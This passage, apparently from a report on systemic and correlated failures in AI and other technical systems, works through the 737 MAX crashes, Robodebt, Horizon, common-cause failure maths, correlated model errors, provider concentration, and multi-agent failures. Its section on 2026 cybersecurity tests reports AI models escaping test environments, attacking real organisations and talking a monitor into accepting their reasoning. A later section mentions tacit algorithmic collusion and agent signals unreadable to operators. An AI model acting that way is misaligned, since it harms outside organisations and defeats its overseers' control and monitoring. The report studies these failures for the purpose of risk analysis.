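Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge the limits of working from public documents. Someone inside the company may hold a duty that the public documents assign to no one. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but the documents described only how they are supposed to work. The researchers used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and they expect that other analysts would have listed different ones. They have not confirmed that any of the problems occurs in practice. The finding about duties is the best supported, because it concerns what outsiders can verify, and the public record is direct evidence of that.

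### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). In both, software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* explains that the software was apparently responding to a single faulty sensor, which indicated that the aircraft was about to stall.

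The trouble started in the design of MCAS, which Boeing created for a rare kind of high-speed turn and later extended to low speeds, where it had to move the tail much further. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one. Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessments to match.

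Certification should have caught this. The FAA, which approves aircraft designs, had delegated a large share of the approvals to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review accepted delegation as normal practice worldwide, but found that the FAA office in charge had too few specialists and knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. There were also signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees handling approvals. Because the MAX was a revision of a 1967 aircraft, the rules also let Boeing concentrate on individual changes without fully analysing how they would interact.

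Training was the last chance to catch the error. During certification, someone decided to remove the description of MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board that assesses training needs didn't fully know about the software and couldn't tell what pilots should learn. Boeing had assumed in its analysis that pilots would react at once to the forces on their controls, but the crews faced several alarms at the same time and did not react that way.

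So the FAA's understanding of MCAS was out of date, and many pilots did not know the system existed. Having several layers gave less protection than one might expect, because each layer relied on information from the one before.

The first crash was feedback nobody could miss. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to add a procedure for pilots. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software was not fixed. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and the second crash came 132 days after the first.

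### Robodebt and Horizon

Complaints are another form of feedback, and two government-owned systems, neither of them modern AI, show how little they can achieve. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched records and did simple arithmetic, and Horizon was an accounting system for British post offices.

From 2015, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme compared the earnings that people on welfare had reported with their yearly income in tax records. It often divided the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging gave them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so they appeared to have hidden A$13,000. The government sent a bill, and the recipient had to prove it wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before. In all, the government unlawfully claimed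 at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

The objections were early and correct. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method did not fit the law. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not apply his reasoning to anyone else, and it did not lodge an appeal, which could have led to a public ruling. It settled each successful complaint as a single case and learned nothing from it about the rule. It also had a reason not to question the rule, because the government had already counted on more than a billion dollars in savings. The department did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, when it was losing in the Federal Court.

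The Horizon computer system, which Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office from 1999, sometimes showed money missing from a branch when none was. Subpostmasters, who ran the branches, had to make up shortfalls with their own money. Helpline staff told many who rang that nobody else had the problem. The Post Office also brought its own prosecutions, so a subpostmaster who reported a shortfall could be giving it evidence for a theft charge. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody showed otherwise, and subpostmasters rarely had the records to do so. More than 900 people were convicted before a High Court judge found in 2019 that errors in Horizon could cause such shortfalls.

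Dobbe and colleagues describe dissent as feedback that challenges the basis on which a system operates. In both scandals, the organisation that received the dissent had designed or defended the system and would have lost money or reputation by accepting the dissent. A complaints office is little help unless someone can see the pattern across cases and has the authority to stop the process.

*Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (National Academies, 2025) records a workshop at which Aiha Nguyen described a New York City chatbot that gave businesses wrong information about the law. Tenants and workers who suffered as a result would have had to know which law had been broken, and then complain. At the same workshop, Cristina Banks warned that when companies reward staff for accident-free records, staff may stop reporting accidents.

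### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

In July 2026, AI companies began to disclose that models they were testing for hacking ability had entered real organisations' computers. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In response, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three such incidents, then a fourth in August.

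Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests. Nobody had properly checked the connection beforehand or watched the runs live, and the instructions put no limits on where the model could look. The earliest incident dated from January, so information about it sat in the records for about seven months. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence and that its spring security drive had missed outside tests.

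The models behaved differently after getting through the same kind of opening, so their own conduct is a separate matter. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 kept reasoning that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not. An internal research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points.

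Anthropic also reran Mythos 5 with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the target was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on what it did. Only unambiguous proof stopped it. In July the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It withdrew that judgement in September, saying it had relied too much on the models' own statements about what they believed. It now attributes the models' conduct to biased reasoning and recklessness, but maintains that a properly sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents.

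In two other cases, harmful conduct didn't require a mistaken connection, even if it did in Anthropic's four incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model still took unauthorised actions. OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed.

It is less clear whether newer models are safer. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether such improvements come from better training or from newer models detecting that they are being tested. The models' own reasoning is also an unreliable source of feedback. In a trial, one of Anthropic's new monitors missed the Mythos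 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

### Blaming the system, the part or the person

Critics of explanations like Leveson's object that blaming "the system" can hide a faulty component or excuse a responsible person. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents Anthropic's incidents as a supply chain problem rather than four separate model failures, because one partner built all the tests. The partner did play a role, but if Anthropic had kept to its July explanation, it might have closed the connection without addressing the models' recklessness. MCAS also had faults of its own. The FAA (2022) lists its reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the tail, so an account of the crashes that covered only delegation and manuals would be inadequate.

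An equally serious objection is that when many people share a decision, each can blame the others. The royal commission on Robodebt criticised ministers and senior officials by name and put its recommendations for possible legal action against individuals in a sealed chapter.

Leveson's approach can account for all of this. Thomas's list of causes includes both a broken sensor and a badly written rule, and analysts who use STPA have to record which controller is responsible for each safety limit. Carlucci and colleagues complained that the published frameworks leave some duties unassigned. At the National Academies workshop, Missy Cummings proposed that any organisation whose AI could cause harm should appoint a chief AI officer. A systems analysis can therefore make it easier to hold somebody responsible, provided it names the person who holds each duty.

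Rasmussen objected to inquiries that stop at the last person to act. He argued that they can nearly always find a broken rule, because nobody follows every rule to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by "working to rule". The Post Office blamed the people at the bottom for years while the errors in Horizon continued. Rasmussen also thought that if somebody removed one cause of an accident, another would very likely set it off later.

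The later history of the 737 MAX supports him only in part. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once per event, and the FAA required simulator training before pilots flew the aircraft again. MCAS has not caused a crash since. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because factory workers had not refitted four bolts. US investigators blamed Boeing's training and supervision of those workers and criticised the FAA's oversight. The changes to MCAS had fixed one dangerous component, but they could not correct these failures of supervision.

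## Failures with a shared cause

Boeing's revised MCAS compares two sensors, which helps only if they don't fail for the same reason. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measure the angle of the airflow froze in almost the same position on a Lufthansa Airbus climbing away from Bilbao. The software accepted the two readings that agreed, rejected the correct one and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots regained control.

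A common-cause failure happens when several parts fail together because they depend on the same thing or suffer the same shock. In a cascade, one part's failure causes the next, whereas neither frozen sensor affected the other. Cutting the connections between parts can stop a cascade, but it would not protect twelve electricity companies that use the same faulty forecaster, because all twelve would still run short on the same cold evening. Any company that had planned to buy power from its neighbours would find them short too.

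Parts can come to share a cause of failure in several ways:

- They use the same AI model, as the twelve companies do.
- They buy from the same provider. If it goes bankrupt or withdraws a model, every customer loses the service at once, even if they use it for unrelated work.
- They run in the same cloud region, a group of data centres that one company operates in one area. Models from two rival developers can go down together if both developers rent computers there.
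- Their models learned from the same data. Two developers who train separate forecasters on the same 20 mild winters will probably both underestimate a severe one.
- They install the same update. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.
- They suffer the same outside shock. The tsunami of March 2011 knocked out all but one of the emergency generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station.

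A deployer usually knows which model it bought but may not know what data the developer used or where the developer's computers are. Two suppliers can therefore look independent even when they rely on the same data or keep their computers in the same place.

### Why backups protect less than they seem to

Suppose the electricity company has three safeguards against an unsafe schedule, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in a million. Reliability engineers correct this figure with the beta factor, β, which is the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a cause common to all of them. The chance that all of them fail is then roughly

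βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

where q is the chance that one safeguard fails and n is the number of safeguards. The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If a tenth of failures are shared, the result is 0.001 + 0.009³, or about once in a thousand. That is a thousand times worse than the first estimate, and the second term contributes almost nothing to it.

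| Safeguards | Chance that each fails | Share of failures in common | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | none | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 10% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 3 | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |

A fourth safeguard of the same kind adds almost no protection here. Making each of the three existing safeguards twice as reliable halves the danger, while making them less alike can cut it by a factor of ten.

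The formula is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every safeguard. β is also hard to estimate, because joint failures are rare. For well-separated hardware, engineers often assume that β is between 1% and 10%. It can be much higher for identical software, because every copy responds to the same input in the same way. On the first Ariane 5 flight, in 1996, the rocket's main and backup guidance units ran the same program. Both shut down because of the same arithmetic error, less than a tenth of a second apart, and the rocket broke up.

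The same reasoning applies when one AI checks another's work. Suppose the electricity company's optimiser produces 1,000 schedules, of which 20 are unsafe, and a second AI model reviews them all. In tests with planted errors the reviewer caught 90%, so the company expects two unsafe schedules to get through. But suppose half of the unsafe schedules come from a mistake that both models make, such as overestimating how much power wind farms deliver in freezing fog. The reviewer passes all ten of those and misses one of the other ten, so 11 get through.

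The company would not have found this problem through its tests, because people who plant errors choose the kinds they already know about. Buying a reviewer that catches 99% of planted errors would hardly help, since the ten shared mistakes would still get through. How realistic this example is depends on how many mistakes different models share.

### How often different models make the same mistake

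Engineers have known since the 1980s that programs written by different people can still fail on the same inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same cases far more often than expected by chance, partly because some cases were hard for everybody.

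Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes the first large study of commercial AI. Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and their colleagues compared nine commercial models for text, images and speech, three of each, on 11 datasets with 1.7 million data points. In every setting, the models all succeeded or all failed on the same case more often than the researchers' baseline predicted. When one model improved, this mainly helped people whom the other models already classified correctly.

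They also compared three models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. The models' results matched more often than the baseline predicted on darker skin, and slightly less often on lighter skin. The dermatologists showed no such difference, though two doctors are a very small sample.

Research on language models has since found similar patterns. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 349 models from one public leaderboard, 71 from another, and 20 that rated résumés. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, random errors would match a third of the time. One model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed any connection between them.

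More accurate models also had more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also found that AI models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Both findings suggest that it is harder for a company to get an AI reviewer that is both capable and independent.

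A majority vote among models helps less when they make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made errors independently, their majority would be right on 99.6% of questions.

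Copies of one model add even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten agents that ran on the same model trade on their forecasts. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. The number of independent forecasters that n such agents are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

which comes to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%. That gap is well within the margin of error, so the fair reading is that the other nine agents added nothing measurable.

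Using models from different companies may not prevent shared failures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes, and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar design as possible reasons. But these correlations exaggerate how much the models share mistakes. If three excellent forecasters all give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, all three are off by the same amount, although none of them made a mistake.

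Jo (2026) makes this doubt a general objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Any claim that models agree too much depends on a baseline for how much they should agree, and on which models and questions the analyst counts. Jo found that changing these choices can make estimates of excess agreement almost disappear.

Unrelated models can miss the same questions more often than their error rates suggest, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two unrelated models answer 100 questions, of which 90 are easy and ten are hard. Each model gets every easy question right and half of the hard ones wrong, so each has an error rate of 5%. An analyst who ignores difficulty expects both to miss the same question 0.25% of the time. The true figure is 2.5%, ten times as high, because both models miss a quarter of the hard questions. An analyst who allows for difficulty expects this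 figure and finds no excess.

For a deployer that relies on one model to check another, 2.5% is the figure that matters whatever its cause, but the cause affects the remedy. If two models share errors because they learned from the same data, a model with different training may help. If they share errors because some cases are hard, another supplier's model will probably miss those cases too, and the deployer needs a different kind of check, such as a fixed limit on how low the reserve may go. Most of these measurements come from exam questions and forecasting, so a deployer would have to measure shared errors on its own work to know its β.

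### Dependence on a few providers

A provider's failure can disable several models at once, even if they never make the same mistakes as each other. Financial authorities have studied this danger closely because so many banks buy from the same technology companies.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, reported in October 2025 that heavy reliance on a few suppliers of AI models, specialised chips and cloud computing can create vulnerabilities when alternatives are few. It also found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked comparable data. In December 2025, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, listed concentration among providers and uniformity of models among the features of AI that could increase systemic risk.

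In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that an outage at one AI provider could disrupt many firms if they could not switch quickly to another. It also warned that, even without an outage, many firms using models with the same weakness could all misjudge the same risks and lend at the wrong price.

Good numbers are scarce. In the Bank's 2024 survey, the three most common suppliers in each category made up 73% of the cloud providers firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. The model figure probably understates the dependence, because several model providers may rent computers from the same cloud company. A count of suppliers also doesn't show how long a bank could manage without one of them. The authorities have described a structure in which a common-cause failure could be large, but they haven't estimated how likely one is.

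### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage, and one of its most heavily used groups of data centers is in northern Virginia. At 2:48 a.m. Eastern Time on 20 October 2025, programs there could no longer find DynamoDB, a database that many customers and many of Amazon's own services depend on. DynamoDB's entry in the directory that turns internet names into addresses was empty, though the database itself was intact.

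Amazon explained the cause in a report a few days later. One program plans which addresses the directory should list. Three copies of another program, in separate data centres, apply the plans, so that the system can keep working if one copy fails. That night one copy ran very slowly and wrote an old plan over a newer one. Another copy had just finished installing the newer plan and was clearing out old ones, so it deleted the old plan that was now in use. The deletion emptied the directory entry and blocked further automatic updates, so engineers had to restore the entry by hand.

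The database was back in just under three hours, but the failure had spread to Amazon's system for starting new virtual servers, which uses DynamoDB to keep track of its physical machines. That system had lost contact with many of the machines, and when it tried to reconnect to them all at once, requests expired faster than it could complete them. Engineers had to limit the incoming work and restart parts of the system. Amazon reported that all services were normal at about 6 p.m., some 15 hours after the outage began.

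This was a cascade inside Amazon but a common-cause failure for its customers. Snapchat, Signal, Lloyds Bank, the British tax authority and the AI search company Perplexity all had problems that morning, and none had caused the others' problems. Some companies that kept their systems in other regions were affected too, because a few of Amazon's worldwide functions, such as changing users' access rights, depended on the Virginia region.

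The three copies protected Amazon against the loss of a data centre, but not against a flaw in how the copies worked together. With only one copy, this collision could not have happened. The failure closely fits Perrow's warning that each safety device is another part that can fail.

### Did rushed patches cause the outages of November 2026?

In the week from 12 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email, American air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency, Apple and United Airlines. A popular explanation was that AI had found so many security flaws that organisations were installing security patches too fast to test them. If so, the same outside shock caused all the failures, even though the systems were largely unconnected.

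*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Washington Sun report that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. The newspaper's sources were three unnamed people familiar with private talks. *'A failure of implementation': AI played a key role in some outages* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked botched patches to the NSA and bank outages. Both accounts may come from the same briefings, so the second may add less support than it appears to.

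There is no doubt that the number of patches has grown. Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, as Stanciuc reports. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, according to Forlini. If every fix has the same small chance of breaking something, eight times as many fixes will cause about eight times as many breakages, even if nobody skips a test. (The real increase may be smaller, since Microsoft bundles many fixes into one update.)

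Several security experts believe that organisations are also skipping tests. Yuval Itzchakov, of the company A Security, told Reuters that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, "often without the full testing cycle" (The Straits Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026). Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, blamed "a deluge of patches" for some of the outages. These experts were describing a general pattern and did not present records from the systems that failed.

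Officials denied that the outages were connected. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said they were "different in their causation", according to *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026). But he was mainly ruling out an attack, and in the same week he said that patching was at times causing short-term disruption. Outages with different immediate causes can still share pressure to patch quickly, so his statements don't settle whether these were connected, and each outage has to be examined separately.

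Microsoft has published the most detail. Its *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure to a hidden defect in Windows, in a configuration specific to the Exchange Online email service. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the email servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal and says it would have been harmless without the defect. This failure is much closer to one of Perrow's accidents than to a botched emergency patch.

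JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug in its internal hardware systems, according to Free Press Journal's *JPMorgan Chase 'Resolves' Technical Outage That Delayed Customer Transactions*. A bad patch can introduce a bug, but so can almost any other change. It is also unclear how many banks had faults of their own. Forlini lists Bank of America and Wells Fargo among the banks with outages that week, while Bussewitz and Sweet (2026), in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*, reported that Monday that Bank of America and Citigroup had no problems. U.S. Bank said its systems were not directly affected but its customers' payments to other institutions might be late, which looks like a fault at Chase spreading to the people who deal with Chase.

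The NSA outage is the strongest case for the patching theory. The agency attributed it to "scheduled routine maintenance". In *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say*, DiMolfetta (2026) cites unnamed sources who said it might be linked to a series of software upgrades. Both explanations fit the account from Warner's office. But scheduled routine maintenance is hard to reconcile with a rush to patch, and the NSA has not said publicly what the maintenance was for.

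| Outage | Explanation on the record | Evidence of rushed patching |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | Hidden Windows defect, exposed by maintenance, moved traffic and peak demand | None in Microsoft's explanation |
| Air traffic control, 13 November | Two incompatible types of router, a problem made worse by a switch from copper to fibre | None |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug in internal hardware systems | Unnamed sources and a senator's spokesperson |
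| NSA, 17 November | Scheduled routine maintenance | The same, plus unnamed sources on software upgrades |
| Apple, 17 November | Internal update | Unknown, as an update need not be a security patch |
| United Airlines, same week | Internal system outage | None |

The air traffic control entry gives the contractor L3Harris's account, which Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. Nobody involved has blamed a security patch.

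Rushed patching is a plausible cause of two of the six outages, but it has not been established as a cause of any. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) is probably right that the week's failures had a mixture of causes. An executive who has to explain an outage to Congress also has some reason to blame a flood of AI-found flaws rather than neglected old systems. John Cosgrove, a security adviser quoted by The Straits Times, thinks AI contributed both because banks and others used it for short-term savings, which left them with a technical deficit, and because it now brings changes faster than they can keep up with.

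Patching more slowly has its own risks, because attackers have AI tools too. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit, compared the disruption from patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is better than letting it collapse. Organisations might choose better which flaws to patch first. Researchers and companies disclosed about 100,000 flaws in 2026, and attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or 1.4%, according to The Straits Times. The true share is probably higher, since some attacks go unnoticed.

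### The case for a few good providers

The number of patches is also a reason to use large providers. A small company that runs its own email server has to install each fix itself, and may have only one technician. Amazon and Microsoft employ thousands of specialists and can spread the cost over millions of customers. Their failures make the news partly because many people notice them at once, while small companies' failures happen on different days and attract no attention.

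Suppose 100 banks run their own computers, and each is down for 20 hours a year at unrelated times. If they all move to one provider that is down for only five hours a year, their combined downtime falls from 2,000 hours to 500, and the average customer is much better off. But all 100 banks are now down together for those five hours, whereas with separate computers, five or more would have been down together for only about two minutes a year.

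Which arrangement is better depends on whether harm grows faster than the number of banks that are down. If one bank is down, its customers can often pay with another card, but if all of them are down, shops can't take card payments. For an online game, the total number of lost hours is probably the right measure, so one excellent provider is the better choice. For payments or emergency calls, the harm from five hours with no service anywhere could easily outweigh the benefit of the 1,500 hours saved.

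A similar trade-off applies to models. The best single model in the Colombian law test beat the vote of 15 models, so a firm that insists on variety may lose accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the theory for and against sharing an algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that firms can each gain by adopting the same scoring algorithm and still leave society worse off, because their errors then coincide. Peng and Garg found in 2024 that a shared algorithm can help applicants find suitable matches, but that it makes results more extreme for applicants at high risk, who may be accepted by every firm or by none.

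Using several providers is not always safer either. The software that switches between them can itself fail, and staff who know two clouds moderately well may make more mistakes than staff who know one thoroughly. The electricity company could reasonably buy the most accurate forecaster available, even if its eleven neighbours use it too, provided it stops relying on those neighbours for spare power when the forecaster is wrong.

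## Failures that arise when AI systems interact

AI systems can cause a failure by responding to one another, even when none of them is faulty. Such a failure is an example of emergent behaviour, a pattern that parts produce by interacting, though nobody built any single part to produce it.

Suppose 50,000 of the electricity company's customers each have an AI agent that charges the family car when power is cheapest. The company publishes the next day's prices, and the lowest is at 2 a.m. At 2 a.m., 50,000 chargers each start drawing 7 kW, which adds 350 MW of demand, nearly six times the company's 60 MW reserve. The company then raises the 2 a.m. price, so the next night the whole surge moves to 3 a.m. Every agent has done what its owner asked, and a test of one charger would have shown only an extra 7 kW, not the surge.

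Engineers foresaw the danger of many devices switching on at once, and Britain requires home car chargers to add a random delay, normally up to ten minutes, before they start. Agents that run on language models can also all choose the same option. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine jobs were waiting for two resources, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. When the agents shared a record of an earlier success, all 24 groups sent every job to the larger resource, so six jobs got done instead of the possible eight. People may spread out better. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a test in which people and agents received the same warning before choosing a road. More than half of the 240 people had an average travel time under 60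 minutes, but none of the agents did.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures between agents by what the agents are trying to do. Agents with a common goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents can collude, cooperating at somebody else's expense. The paper also lists conditions that make such failures more likely, including destabilising feedback, which is easiest to see in a stock market.

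### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). An SEC adviser explained how they had reached them a few weeks later (Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*). The trouble began in the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows 500 large American companies. All times are Eastern:

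- **Morning to 2:30 p.m.** Standing offers to buy the E-Mini fell from about 100,000 contracts to fewer than 50,000.
- **2:32 p.m.** A fund manager started an automated program to sell 75,000 contracts. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume that the market had traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.
- **2:40 p.m.** Offers to buy were down to 15,000 contracts. Over the next four minutes or so they fell to about 1,000, and the price dropped more than 5%.
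- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27 p.m.** High-frequency traders, whose software can buy and sell within thousandths of a second, traded more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other. Their combined holdings grew by only about 200.
- **2:45:28 p.m.** An automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, and the price began to recover.
- **After 2:45 p.m.** The crisis reached individual shares, some of which changed hands for a penny. Most prices were back near their earlier levels by about 3 p.m.

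The selling program treated high trading volume as a sign that many people wanted to buy. After a minute with 10,000 trades, it would try to sell 900 contracts in the next minute. If fast traders then passed contracts among themselves and pushed volume to 30,000, it would try to sell 2,700, even though no new buyer had arrived. The program's own sales helped cause that extra trading.

A different loop spread the damage to shares. Trading firms told the SEC that prices were moving so fast that they couldn't tell real movements from errors in their data. Many reached their own risk limits and stopped buying, which was prudent for each firm but left fewer buyers for the others. Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later. According to Berman, the whole market had less than about $25 million of buying available at the first price. He thought the firms' own pauses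 made things worse because they came at different times, whereas the exchange's pause had stopped everyone in the E-Mini at once.

The 2010 flash crash did not require any machine to malfunction. In *The Flash Crash*, Andrei Kirilenko and his colleagues found that high-frequency traders behaved that day much as they had on the three days before, and concluded that they did not cause the crash. But at least one component was badly designed, a program that sold billions of dollars' worth of contracts without taking the price into account. There was also some deliberate manipulation. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash, though people still dispute how much his orders contributed to it.

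### A power grid full of agents

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), from the German institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, examines whether something similar could happen to electricity. It describes a grid with four layers. The first is homes whose AI agents run the heating, solar panels and battery. In the second, "virtual power plants" pool many homes and trade their electricity as if they were one power station. The third is the national grid, and the fourth is the lines between countries. Human operators run the national control rooms today, but the scenario adds AI agents there and at the borders.

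Herding in an electricity market starts with something small, such as a forecast that some trading agents treat as a reason to buy. The price rises a little, trend-following agents buy too, and the trade press reports the rise, which attracts more buyers. Eventually the price has little to do with the cost of generating electricity, and a power station failure or a wave of selling brings it down. The agents don't have to copy each other on purpose. Models from different companies make similar errors, which could help start the process.

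Tacit collusion is collusion without an agreement. Suppose two rival companies each use a pricing algorithm designed to maximise profit. One algorithm raises its price slightly, and the other learns that it earns more by matching the rise than by undercutting it. Because the rise was profitable, the first algorithm tries another. Customers end up paying roughly what they would under an illegal cartel, even though the companies have never communicated.

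Markets could also become unstable because trading agents use different strategies. Some follow trends, some bet against them, and some make small purchases to fake a trend and then sell to the agents that follow it. Agents that bet against a trend usually steady a market, but Darius and colleagues think the mixture could produce one bubble after another.

The most direct proposed route to a blackout involves agents that learn to coordinate through signals they invent. These signals can be very efficient, but operators can't read them. If an unfamiliar event or an attacker disrupts the signals, the coordination that kept the grid stable could fail, and staff would struggle to find out why. The evidence for this route comes largely from laboratory work with trained agents, and the route would require a grid operator to let its equipment depend on messages that nobody understands.

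In the study's other scenario, a citizen's agent applies for a welfare payment, and an authority's agent estimates the risk of fraud, perhaps using the applicant's postcode. The authority's agent passes the label "high risk" to other agencies without its reasoning. Their agents use similar data and reach similar conclusions, so one mistake looks like several independent findings. In practice, citizens end up with a social score, although nobody set out to create one. The applicant faces more checks and gives up. The system then treats the fall in applications as a fall in need, and the budget shrinks.

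Parts of this scenario have happened. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined official records to flag possible welfare fraud, and the government used it only in poor neighbourhoods. But SyRI was a single risk-scoring system, and Darius and colleagues know of no welfare service that has deployed interacting agents like those they describe.

Scenarios like these show how a failure could happen, but not how often. The welfare scenario takes about six steps to get from a mistaken score to a general loss of trust in the state. If each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, all six would occur about 12% of the time. At 50% a step, they would occur less than 2% of the time. The real probabilities are unknown, but deployers can still use the steps as a list of places to intervene, for instance by making the label expire or by sending the reasons along with it.

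### Teams of agents with one goal

Three experiments published in autumn 2026 measured how groups of agents behave. In one, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told that the software should catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient.

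No software could both catch nearly all the sepsis cases and keep costs down. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them would cost $1,445 a patient even with no false alarms. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

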